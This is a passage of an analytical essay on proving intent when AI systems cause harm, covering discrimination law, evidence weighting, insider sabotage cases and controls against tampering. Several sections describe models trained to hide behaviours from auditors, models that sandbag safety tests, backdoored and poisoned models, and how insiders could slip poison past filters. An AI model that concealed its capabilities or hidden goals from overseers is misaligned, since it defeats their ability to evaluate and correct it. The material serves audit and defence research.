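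The main defence to a claim of indirect discrimination is objective justification, which requires the company to show that it had a legitimate aim and that its practice was a proportionate way to pursue it. A lender could call accurate prediction a legitimate aim, but it would struggle to call Model 2 proportionate if the court knew about Model 1. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that this standard depends heavily on the circumstances, so companies and applicants often cannot tell in advance whether a practice is legal.

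Proof is the larger problem, since a refused applicant sees only one decision and the bank may never have looked for a pattern. European courts can sometimes shift the burden of proof to the defendant. In *Danfoss*, a Danish case from 1989, an employer paid individual supplements that nobody outside management could explain, and men earned on average 6.85 per cent more than women. The EU's Court of Justice held that an employer must prove its pay system does not discriminate if the system completely lacks transparency and women in a fairly large workforce earn less on average. If courts took the same approach to lending, lenders would have a reason to avoid opaque models. Applicants would still need the averages, which customers may find harder to collect than employees would.

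The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 drops the need for intent in a different area. It bans certain AI systems that manipulate people, or that exploit their age, disability or poverty, "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting their behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The word "effect" extends the ban to someone who did not plan the distortion or who denies planning it. If the shop manager's model learned to exploit confused elderly customers, she could not escape the ban just by saying that she had only asked for profit.

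One of the Act's bans still refers to intent, since it covers "purposefully manipulative" techniques. Whose purpose counts could be disputed when a model has developed the technique during training. These bans do not cover the lender's case, because Model 2 manipulates nobody, so an applicant in Europe would have to rely mainly on discrimination law.

### Whether tests of intent can survive opaque models

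Before the United States fell back on intent, scholars had doubted for several years that it could work for AI at all. Tests of intent appear in almost every field of law, and they depend on what a person foresaw or why they acted. The lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that these questions have no useful answer if nobody can explain or predict a model's decisions. For example, a trader might tell a model to make money and have no idea that it will learn to manipulate the market. A court would then find nobody who intended the manipulation, even though it took place.

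Bathaee proposed a sliding scale, in which a plaintiff would have to prove less the more a company lets an opaque model act alone. If people supervise the model or can understand it, the plaintiff would have to prove intent and causation as usual. Bathaee opposed making companies liable for all harm regardless of fault, and also opposed detailed transparency rules, because both could stifle innovation and keep small firms out of the market.

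This suits the trader better than the lender's insider, who foresaw and wanted the harm, even if Model 2 is opaque. A test of intent would give the right answer about the insider if the court had the evidence. The sliding scale would help by requiring less evidence when the model is opaque, which would also remove one reason for choosing an opaque model. But it would also reward a company for appearing to supervise. A lender whose underwriter approved refusals without checking them could call this human supervision and make every applicant prove intent in full.

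In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the premise that present AI programs do not have intentions as people do. If liability depends on intention, a company might escape it by replacing an employee with a program. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge the use of AI by objective standards, which the law already applies to many human activities. Under such standards, a court can presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, require them to take reasonable care, or hold them liable without fault. The duties would fall on the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program, not on the program itself.

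Ayres and Balkin take their examples from defamation and copyright. In the US, a public figure who sues a journalist for defamation has to prove that the journalist knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This rule keeps people from becoming too frightened to discuss public affairs. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program cannot be frightened, so a false statement from a chatbot is more like an injury from a badly designed product. In their view, a court should ask whether the company took reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

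An objective standard would make most of the insider's precautions pointless. The lender would have to show that it had chosen Model 2 with reasonable care, and it could hardly do so if nobody had compared the wrongful refusals in the two groups. But the standard cannot distinguish the insider from the careless colleague who took the first model on the list, because both would have failed to take reasonable care.

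People who want to keep intent at the centre think the difference between causing a result and seeking it is too important to lose. Joe Morissette, a scrap dealer in Michigan, took some rusting bomb casings from an Air Force range, believing they had been abandoned, and sold them for $84. A court convicted him of stealing government property. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1952 because the jury had not had to decide whether he meant to steal. On this view, condemning someone as a thief, or as a racist, for a result they did not seek is unjust and makes the accusation carry less weight when it is true.

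Another argument rests on fair notice, the principle that people should be able to know whether they are breaking the law before they act. A lender knows whether it is trying to exclude a racial group, but it may not know whether someone will later find a fairer model, and Laufer and colleagues showed that on existing data someone almost always can. The reasonable search for a fairer model that Black, Koepke and colleagues propose would answer much of this objection, because a lender can know whether it has searched.

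Supporters of the CFPB's rule also worry that companies will avoid unequal results by taking race into account. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well enough and the city feared a disparate impact claim. The firefighters who had expected promotion sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had committed disparate treatment against them. A lender that picks Model 1 before anyone has applied is in a better position than New Haven, because it takes no result away from anyone and applies one rule to all applicants. But it would have compared the models by race, and a lender worried about lawsuits from either side might prefer not to make that comparison.

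Much of this disagreement arises because the positions address different legal consequences. Morissette faced a criminal conviction, while Ayres and Balkin mainly ask who should pay for harm and who should prevent it. A legal system could require proof of intent only for punishment, and use effects or reasonable care to decide whether a lender must replace a model and compensate applicants. US employment law comes close to this by reserving its heavier damages for intentional discrimination. Under the new Regulation B, however, an applicant for a personal loan must prove intent even to get Model 2 replaced, unless a state law helps them.

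## How investigators can tell design from accident

An applicant who has to prove intent usually starts with a set of refusals, which could result from design, carelessness or chance. The lender's insider and the careless colleague could both have picked Model 2. At another lender, Model 2 might be the only model anyone trained, and the gap between the groups might come from an unlucky random starting value.

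Investigators can weigh each piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if someone had planned the harm than if no one had. A clue that turns up six times as often in planned cases as in unplanned ones has a "likelihood ratio" of 6. Using Bayes' rule, they multiply the earlier odds that the harm was planned by this ratio to get the new odds.

### Three clues about Model 2

The figures here and below are invented. Out of 10,000 companies like the lender, 100 have a model that someone chose in order to harm a group, and the other 9,900 do not, so the odds of design are 1 to 99.

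An investigator at the lender finds three clues. Model 2 treats the two groups very differently, which happens in 90 per cent of planned cases and 30 per cent of unplanned ones. The lender rejected a fairer model without writing down a reason, which happens in 60 per cent of planned cases and 10 per cent of unplanned ones. A message shows that someone knew about the gap before the model's release, and such messages exist in 60 per cent of planned cases and 2 per cent of unplanned ones.

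| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio of the new clue | Planned cases that fit | Unplanned cases that fit | Chance of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Gap between the groups | 3 | 90 | 2,970 | 3% |
| Fairer model rejected, no written reason | 6 | 54 | 297 | 15% |
| Message showing knowledge before release | 30 | 32 | 6 | 85% |

A journalist or regulator would notice the gap first, but gaps arise by accident so often that design remains very unlikely even after one is found. Nearly all the change in the estimated probability of design comes from the lender's records.

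The answer also depends on how common masking is. The same clues would put the chance of masking at 35 per cent if it occurred in only one model in 1,000, and at 98 per cent if it occurred in one in ten. Nobody knows the true rate, so an investigator's figure of 85 per cent rests partly on a guess.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that within the planned cases, and within the unplanned ones, finding one clue makes the others no more likely. This is doubtful because the unplanned cases include people who noticed the harm and tolerated it. Suppose this happened at 900 of the 9,900 companies with unplanned harm, and nobody at the other 9,000 knew about the gap. Only people who knew could have written the message, so the 2 per cent of unplanned cases with a message would all be among the 900, and about 22 per cent of the 900 would have one. Suppose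 also that the gap and the unexplained rejection are as common among the 900 as among the planned cases. About 107 of the 900 would then show all three clues, compared with 32 planned cases. The chance of design would be 23 per cent instead of 85, even though each clue taken alone has the same likelihood ratio as before.

A message that proves the insider knew about the harm therefore mainly rules out ignorance. To tell whether the insider wanted the harm or only tolerated it, investigators need to know when the insider learned of it. If the insider had both models' results before recommending Model 2, switching to the other model would have had no downside, and someone who only tolerated the harm would probably have switched. If the results arrived after the credit committee had approved Model 2, switching would have meant a delay, and tolerance becomes a good explanation. The lender's records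 of when the results arrived and when the committee approved Model 2 could settle this better than another 10,000 loan decisions.

### What tests of a model can reveal

Paired tests change one fact about an applicant and compare the model's answers. They are excellent evidence of what a model does, and the bouncer problem does not arise if the investigator can run the real model. But the investigator has to think of the right fact to change.

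In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an investigator could identify a behaviour that they had planted. They trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some were easy to see, such as flattering every user. Others appeared only in certain conversations, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The researchers used different combinations of behaviour and training to make 56 models, and trained all of them not to admit the hidden behaviour.

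The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. This rose to 58.0 per cent with the most useful extra tool, which had another model write varied texts for the suspect model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models but never did as well as the best black-box tools.

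The agent's success also depended on how the model behaved and how it had been trained. In ordinary conversation, the agent identified a model that withheld information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but identified one that agreed with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs with the group of models easiest to audit and 22.2 per cent with the hardest group. An investigator who does not know how a suspect model was trained cannot tell which of these figures applies.

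One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The agent rarely found this by talking to the model. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and it identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Lamerton and Roger had a similar result with secret loyalties. The auditor missed them in black-box tests until it knew the beneficiary.

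Allowing ten guesses makes sense in a search for leads, but it would be a poor standard for an accusation, because the agent isn't penalized for the nine wrong ones. Every model in the experiment also had a hidden behavior, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent would wrongly accuse a model without one. An investigator who found the preference for Russia in a real model would still have to determine whether someone had put it there or the model had learned it from ordinary text.

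Asking a model about its faults does not solve this problem. One tool altered each model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent when it used this tool, partly because the altered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on them.

### When the auditors accused the innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models. Sandbagging is when a model conceals how capable it is. A dishonest developer could use it to get a dangerous model through a safety test, then claim that the test was too easy or that the model had since improved.

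One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they performed below their real ability on at least one test. The other three did not, but one of them overused double negatives and another sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. A second team of three or four people then had 160 hours of working time to decide which models were sandbagging.

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three innocent models, with a stated confidence above 90 per cent for each. They said they were confident that only one model should be released, and that model was one of the two sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three right answers on average. The auditors went wrong in large part because they took the innocent models' strange behaviour for signs of concealment.

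The auditors then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. If a model improves sharply after training on one correct answer to a test question, it may have had the ability all along. Training exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, and they finished with two of five classifications correct. But some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, because a single example can teach a model what kind of answer a test requires.

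The result comes from one team auditing five models, and the team's opponents had designed the models that weren't sandbagging to look as if they were. It therefore doesn't show how often real audits go wrong, but it is a reason to be wary when an investigator feels certain. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, which they can do without first deciding whether a model is sandbagging.

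Human auditors did better in an earlier exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which Sheshadri and colleagues describe. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Unlike investigators of a real complaint, however, all four teams knew there was something to find.

### Training data and earlier versions

Training data can show what someone taught a model. Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag a change to ordinary code, but poisoned data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model. Investigators therefore need the data itself and a record of where each file came from and who added it. If a model favours one construction company because of a thousand pages copied from the public web, the cause may be the company's own marketing. A thousand invented loan files that an employee wrote the week before training would be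 much harder to explain as an accident.

If an earlier version of the model survives, investigators can compare the two versions, which researchers call model diffing. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes one form of this, in which the investigator gives both versions the same ordinary text and averages the differences in their internal activity. The averaged differences point towards particular words, which suggest what the later training was about. The investigator can also push the model's internal activity further in the same direction, which exaggerates whatever the model learned and makes it easier to see.

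Such comparisons work well in the laboratory. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent using them identified the aim of the later training much more often than agents that could only question the models. The tests used 33 specially trained models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. But each model had learned one narrow thing, which, according to the paper, made the traces of training artificially strong. Ordinary training mixes many aims, so its traces would be weaker and more scattered.

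False alarms matter as much as successes if someone's job depends on the result. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) applied its comparison method to two identical copies of a model and correctly reported no meaningful difference. This check is necessary but easy, because real versions always differ. A company might update a chatbot to improve its arithmetic, shorten its answers and stop it swearing in the same week. An investigator would find traces of every change and have to decide whether any was meant to cause harm.

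*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies comparison methods to planted backdoors, including one that gives the model a negative view of a particular person. It describes its score as "a yardstick for comparing methods and not a detector". Even the best possible detector could fail against the kind of backdoor Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable, and it could not identify who made a change. But it could narrow down when the change happened, so the investigator would know whose records to examine.

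### What logs could and could not settle at ByteDance

Code histories and access logs link a change to an account and a time. They were central to a dispute at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In August 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern who, it said, had "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). An internal memo that November alleged that the intern, Tian Keyu, had altered code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company shared out its resources (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*).

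The faults looked like accidents at first. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), summarises a document in which former colleagues describe months of irregular failures. They could not tell whether the hardware, data, settings or code was responsible. Large training runs fail for all of these reasons, so the failures alone were very weak evidence that anyone had caused them deliberately.

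The former colleagues say that on 30 July 2024 the team found altered code on one machine, and that its login records showed only Tian and the machine's owners had used it. When a manager asked Tian why he had logged in, he said he was only studying the code, according to *双面田柯宇* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The article cautions that this account comes from one side, and Tian had not publicly answered its details when the article was published in October 2026.

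If the log is genuine, it shows that his account was used on the machine, but an intern might well log in to read code. The former colleagues also say that the company found files in his personal directory that matched the faults. Those files would be much stronger evidence than the log, though someone helping to investigate the failures might keep copies of faulty code. Investigators could check when the files were created, since files older than the first failure could not be copies made while investigating it.

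Tian's account has changed. In 2024 he repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern and filed a police complaint for defamation, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024). In a podcast in October 2026, he said he had used a program written with GPT's help to stop another intern's jobs about five times in roughly ten days. He said he did so because the intern had been stopping other people's work, and denied wanting more computing power for himself.

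The two sides now agree that he interrupted a colleague's work on purpose, but disagree about how much he did and why. His former colleagues say that the interference affected two projects and lasted at least four months. They also say that the earlier project used no more than 100 processors and began before there was much competition for computing power, which would be hard to reconcile with his stated motive. Complete login records from March to July, held by someone neutral, would be better evidence than either account. They would show whether he logged in a handful of times within ten days, which would fit his account, or repeatedly since the spring, which would fit theirs.

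ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The first court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim, along with the company's demand for a public apology. As of mid-October 2026, ByteDance's appeal was pending. Courts can reject a claim for damages for reasons unrelated to intent, so the ruling does not establish that his account is true.

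### What people wrote to each other

Private messages were decisive in another Chinese case, in which an engineer called Wang deleted 89 terabytes of an AI company's data. *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026), a newspaper report carried by the Chongqing news site Hualong (华龙网), gives a full account.

In the summer of 2024, Wang's department told its staff three times to move their data to new servers and said they would no longer be allowed to use the old ones. On 3 September he logged in to the old servers anyway. He could not find his own department's folder, so he opened one belonging to the games department, started deleting everything in it, and went home. The deletion ran for more than 17 hours. The folder held the games department's AI models and training data, and its staff spent almost 20 days recovering most of the files.

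Wang said it was a mistake. He said he had thought the company had abandoned the old servers and did not know that anyone else's data was still there. This was believable because the notices had told everyone in his department to leave. The log of his commands showed what he had deleted, but was consistent with both a mistake and a deliberate act.

Prosecutors then searched the messages on Wang's phone. He had promised to train models on the company's computers for an acquaintance outside the company, and had mentioned someone who lost a job for using company resources that way. The two men were still discussing changes to a model on the morning of the deletion. A month later, Wang wrote that he would dare to do it again. Prosecutors concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for his private work. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal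 in June 2026.

The messages show that Wang had a motive for clearing space and knew his private work could get him dismissed. They show less directly that he knew the games department still needed its files, because he might have wanted the space and also believed the files were rubbish. The courts, which had other evidence too, rejected that explanation. If the courts were right, Wang acted on purpose, like the burglar who breaks a window, even if he had nothing against the games department.

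Records can also prove what someone did without showing why. A San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft verdict stand, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his acts would benefit the Chinese government.

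### Grok's instructions and its owner's opinions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, bypassing the company's usual review. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not publicly name the person responsible.

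By the company's own account, somebody changed the instructions on purpose, but it is unclear who wanted the change. One employee may have acted alone, as the word "unauthorised" suggests. Or somebody senior may have asked for the change and left an employee to take the blame, which would be agency laundering. Musk had often posted about the same subject. This is some evidence that he had a motive, but his posts could also have motivated an employee who hoped to please or embarrass him.

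xAI would probably have issued the same statement in either case, so the statement itself hardly changes the odds. The edit history of the prompt could identify the account that made the change. Messages from the preceding days could reveal whether anyone had requested it, and the employee's testimony would help if other records supported it. xAI has all of this evidence and outsiders have almost none. It did begin to publish Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders see later changes to the wording but not who asked for them.

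Two months later, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects such as the war in Gaza. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour, which looked like a secret loyalty. He found no instruction in the system prompt to do this and thought it was probably unintended. According to xAI, the model could identify xAI as its maker, and so looked up what the company or Musk had said in order to match their views.

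An investigator with access to the model could check that explanation with a paired test, by telling the model that another company made it and asking the same questions again. If the model then looked up that company's chief executive, the cause would probably be a general habit of deferring to its maker. If it kept searching for Musk, xAI's explanation would look weaker, and the investigator would want to see the training data. Even then, examples that rewarded agreement with Musk would be much better evidence of design than a large number of his posts, because a company that trains on posts from X could easily include those unintentionally.

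### DeepSeek's weaker code

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported a test of DeepSeek's R1 model. R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 per cent of cases when the request contained nothing politically sensitive. When CrowdStrike asked for code for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent, although the mention of Tibet had no bearing on the task.

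A tester needs about 400 attempts with each version of the request to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a difference of this size from luck. CrowdStrike also tried a range of sensitive terms. The largest gap among them is probably partly luck, so the true effect of mentioning Tibet may be somewhat smaller. Even if the gap is real, it does not show what caused it.

One explanation is that someone deliberately trained R1 to give weak code to people whom the Chinese government dislikes. CrowdStrike thought this unlikely. It suggested that training R1 to follow the government's political line might, as a side effect, have led the model to associate certain subjects with something bad and do worse work whenever they appeared. This would be a form of emergent misalignment. A more mundane possibility is that the code alongside such terms in R1's training data was worse than average.

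Investigators could partly separate these explanations without DeepSeek's help, because the company publishes R1's weights. They could run the same test on the earlier model from which DeepSeek made R1. If that model showed the same gap, R1's later training could not have been the original cause. They could also examine the flaws. A saboteur would want flaws that somebody could exploit, so one useful weakness that kept recurring would suggest design, while assorted beginner's errors would fit a side effect better.

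The strongest evidence would be in DeepSeek's training data and internal messages, which the company has not published. Training examples that paired the word "Tibet" with deliberately broken code would be very hard to explain as an accident. Without such records, outsiders can be fairly confident that R1 treated the requests differently, but they cannot tell whether anyone at DeepSeek intended it.

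### What a wrong finding costs

In the lender example, all three clues fitted 32 planned cases and 6 unplanned ones. If an authority accused someone at each of these 38 companies, about one in six accusations would be wrong, and the authority would still miss 68 of the 100 people who had planned the harm. Requiring more proof would protect more innocent people but let more guilty ones escape.

How much proof investigators need before accusing someone depends on how bad a false accusation would be compared with missing a culprit. If a false accusation is k times as bad, an accusation does more good than harm only when the probability that the harm was deliberate is above k/(k + 1). For k = 1 this is 50 per cent, roughly the "more likely than not" standard in civil courts. For k = 10 it is 91 per cent, so even the lender's three clues would not be enough. Replacing Model 2 doesn't require that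 much certainty, because nobody would lose their job as a result.

An accusation can do damage well before a court tests it. ByteDance reported Tian to his university and to two industry anti-fraud alliances, whose members include Alibaba. Social media posts claimed that he had disrupted 8,000 processors and cost the company tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance called seriously exaggerated. He later admitted part of what the company alleged, but the rumours would have spread just as fast about an innocent engineer, who might then find that the employers most likely to hire them had already heard the story.

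Tian's career recovered. A paper he had led won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2024, and by October 2026 investors had valued his new company at $200 million. Few engineers have a prize-winning paper to protect their reputation if they are accused. The intern he reportedly blamed in 2024 also had a reputation to lose, and was falsely accused if the former colleagues' account is correct.

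Investigators can also punish the wrong employee. The clue that raised the odds most at the lender was a message showing that someone knew about the gap between the groups. An engineer who measures wrongful refusals and warns a manager writes that kind of message, while a colleague who never checks leaves no incriminating messages. Investigators therefore have to look at what the writer did next, such as whether they asked for Model 1 or recommended Model 2. If investigators treat the warning as a sign of guilt, other engineers will stop writing them, and the next investigator will have only the refusals as evidence.

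## Process controls that make hidden intent harder to carry out

Investigators can use a login record or a rejected model only if somebody kept it. A company can organize its work so that this evidence exists before anyone complains and no employee can choose Model 2 alone and unobserved. Some controls stop a person from acting alone, some record what people did, and others hold someone responsible for it. Accountants have long used all three kinds against embezzlement, and the controls have made it harder but have not ended it.

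### Taking the decision out of one person's hands

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. In a well-run accounts office, the clerk who enters an invoice cannot also approve the payment. The lender could have one employee assemble the data, another run the training and a third release the finished model, and require each change to be approved by someone other than the person who made it.

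Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve changes to training data, updates to the programs that filter it, and the release of new models. Someone independent should also check that the model going into use is the approved one, because an insider could otherwise get a harmless model approved and then swap it for another. A computer can do this with little effort by comparing the hashes of the two model files. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters a single number in it.

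A second approver helps only if they are shown the information that would reveal the harm. The lender's credit committee approved Model 2 because it saw a good accuracy figure and had no reason to ask for more. It needed a side-by-side comparison with Model 1 that showed the wrongful refusals for each group. The approver must also be free to say no. An approver who reports to the insider, or who approves forty changes a day, adds little protection.

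Banerjee and Aarne suggest separating the teams that build different data filters, so that no insider learns how to get past all of them. They acknowledge that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who still know the full process. Dividing work too finely can also leave nobody who understands the whole design. At least one reviewer outside those teams should therefore be able to see every stage. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known malicious samples in the incoming data. If a filter lets them through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

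An insider can also exploit the random numbers used in training, either by hiding a pattern in them or by repeating the training until a convenient model appears. If one starting value in 50 produces a gap like Model 2's, an insider who tries 100 values has about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. The chance falls to 2 per cent if the insider is limited to a single value and cannot choose it.

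The lender could fix its data and code, name a future time, and use the number a public source publishes then as the starting value. The US standards agency NIST has run such a source for years. People who distrust any single source can each seal a number in an envelope, open the envelopes together and add the numbers. If three people chose 17, 58 and 91, the total is 166, and the last two digits, 66, become the starting value. As long as one of them chose at random and kept the number secret, the others could not have steered the result.

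Eddie Tipton, who worked in computer security for an association of US state lotteries, showed what an insider can do without such a safeguard. He planted code in the machines that drew the winning numbers, which let him predict the numbers on certain dates.

### Reasons, logs and signatures

Kleinberg and colleagues wanted companies to store the components of their models, but a stored target does not show why someone chose it. A decision record adds the reason. For a credit model, it would list the target, inputs and threshold, along with the alternatives the builders considered.

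Employees should write these reasons before they see any results, much as medical researchers register what a trial will measure before it starts. They cannot explain a choice between models that do not exist yet, but the lender can write a meta-rule of the kind Black and colleagues suggest. The rule might be to choose the model with the smallest gap in wrongful refusals from all those within half a percentage point of the best accuracy. This would automatically select Model 1. Anyone who wanted Model 2 would have to request an exception in writing, with both models' results already on file.

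The list of rejected candidate models should come from the training software, not from the insider. If the software logs every run, an insider who trained 100 models and reported three would have to explain the other 97.

An insider with enough access could edit an ordinary log. A tamper-evident log exposes such edits because each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 41 records Model 1's results and the log has reached entry 60. If the insider changes entry 41, the hash in entry 42 no longer matches. Correcting entry 42 moves the mismatch to entry 43, and so on. The insider could recalculate all 19 later entries, but would still be caught if the company had already sent the hash of entry 60 to an outside auditor. The log cannot expose events that were never recorded in it, such as someone training a model on a private laptop.

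Digital signatures link a file to whoever holds the signing key. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep signed records of each version of a model, including its data sources, settings and test results. Developers would record the address and collection time of text from the web, and which model wrote any AI-generated text. They would keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite and log every filter they applied. Saving the model's complete state at every training step would be more thorough, but Banerjee and Aarne expect it to require too much storage without further research.

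Filters need support from other controls because an attacker can submit enough poisoned data to get some past them. Suppose an attacker needs about 287,000 poisoned tokens, or fragments of text, to plant a backdoor, and a filter catches 99.9 per cent of them. The attacker must then submit 287 million tokens, which is still only about 0.0003 per cent of a training set of 100 trillion. This assumes that a very large model needs no more poison than the smaller ones researchers have tested. Requiring signatures on training data does not make poisoned data harmless, since an insider can sign it, but a signature gives investigators a particular key holder to question.

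### Committing to a rule without revealing it

Internal records help only people whom the company lets in, or whom a court sends. Cryptographers have a method that gives outsiders some assurance while the model stays secret. It relies on a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope whose contents nobody can change. The lender would use it as follows:

1. The lender finishes its rule R, which includes the model and the threshold. It picks a long random number r and calculates the hash of both together, c = H(R, r).
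2. It publishes c, with a date, before it takes any applications. Nobody can work out the rule from c. Without r, a competitor could hash one plausible rule after another until a hash matched. The lender, for its part, cannot feasibly find a different rule that gives the same c.
3. For each applicant, the lender makes two more commitments, one to the applicant's data x and one to the decision y.
4. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, a file that convinces anyone who checks it that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The statement here is that R(x) = y for the rule, data and decision in the three envelopes.
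5. Applicants check their own proofs and confirm that they all refer to the same published c.
6. If a court later orders the lender to disclose the rule, the lender hands over R and r, and the court recalculates the hash.

A lender that invents a new rule for each applicant could not pass these checks, because every refusal has to match a rule that the lender fixed in advance. The lender also could not use a discriminatory rule and then show the court an innocent one. If it refused to open the envelope or said it had lost r, the court would not learn the rule, but it could penalise the lender and assume the rule was discriminatory.

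The proofs establish that the lender applied one rule to everyone, but not that anyone chose the rule in good faith. The lender could seal Model 2, apply it faithfully to all 10,000 applicants and pass every check. Even a rule that openly refused one racial group would pass until somebody unsealed it. The proofs also take the data as given, so if the lender entered the wrong income for an applicant, it could correctly prove that its rule refused an applicant with that income.

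Lenders can also prove more about a rule, for instance that it would have made the same decision if the applicant's sex were different. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, describes a system called Confidential-PROFITT for decision trees, models that reach a decision through a series of simple questions. The system lets a developer prove that a tree was trained under fairness constraints without revealing the tree or its training data. Someone still has to choose the constraint. A requirement for nearly equal rates of wrongful refusal would exclude Model 2, but the 80 per cent rule of thumb would allow it.

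Commitments could also protect the evidence about Model 1. If the lender had to publish a hash of every candidate as soon as its training finished, the insider could not later deny that Model 1 had existed. A hash cannot restore a deleted file, but the lender would have to explain where the file had gone.

### Proving what a model learned from

A commitment to a finished model does not show which data produced it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) defines the problem of proving this. A developer has to convince a checker that particular data produced a particular model, and the check must take much less computation than retraining the model. The proposed evidence is the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) that developers routinely keep during training. Later researchers have objected that such checks can miss small amounts of undeclared data, which may be enough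 to create a backdoor.

Zero-knowledge proofs could give much stronger assurance without exposing the data. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes such a proof for XGBoost, a popular method for learning from tables of data such as a lender's records. The proof shows that a model was trained on a dataset the developer had committed to.

Proving how a model was trained is much harder for language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports proving times for further training that adjusts only a small add-on to the main model. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single training step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, 1,000 steps that take a few minutes to run would take roughly 34 to 69 hours to prove. Checking a finished proof takes seconds at most.

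Much of the computing burden arises because the proof has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. One step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer of the model at a time. Full training adjusts all of a model's parameters and takes many more steps.

A developer can instead prove something about the finished model, which takes less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor first chooses what to measure, such as the difference in a model's performance between two groups. The auditor chooses the test material only after the developer has committed to the model, so the developer cannot tune the model to the test. The developer then proves the score without revealing the model.

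Liang and colleagues timed proofs of the main operations on a text of 512 tokens. The proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. A complete audit would take longer because these timings cover only components of it. The method does not establish which data the model was trained on and, like other tests of a model's answers, would probably miss a backdoor.

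*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) instead describes software that records training as it happens. It keeps a signed chain of entries, each with fingerprints of the data used in a step and of the model before and after that step. It then replays a random sample of steps to check that the recorded data produce the recorded change. Anyone with the finished record can check whether a particular document was used in training. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, the software added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use.

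The software replayed 1 per cent of the steps. The chance that this sample includes at least one tampered step is below 10 per cent if an insider tampers with 10 steps, about 63 per cent with 100, and over 99 per cent with 500. Liu and Sharma report nearly certain detection for the amounts of undeclared data that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. For speed, their working version hides its signing secrets in scrambled code on the developer's machines. They assume that the developer cannot extract those secrets or alter the code, which is a strong assumption when an insider controls the machines.

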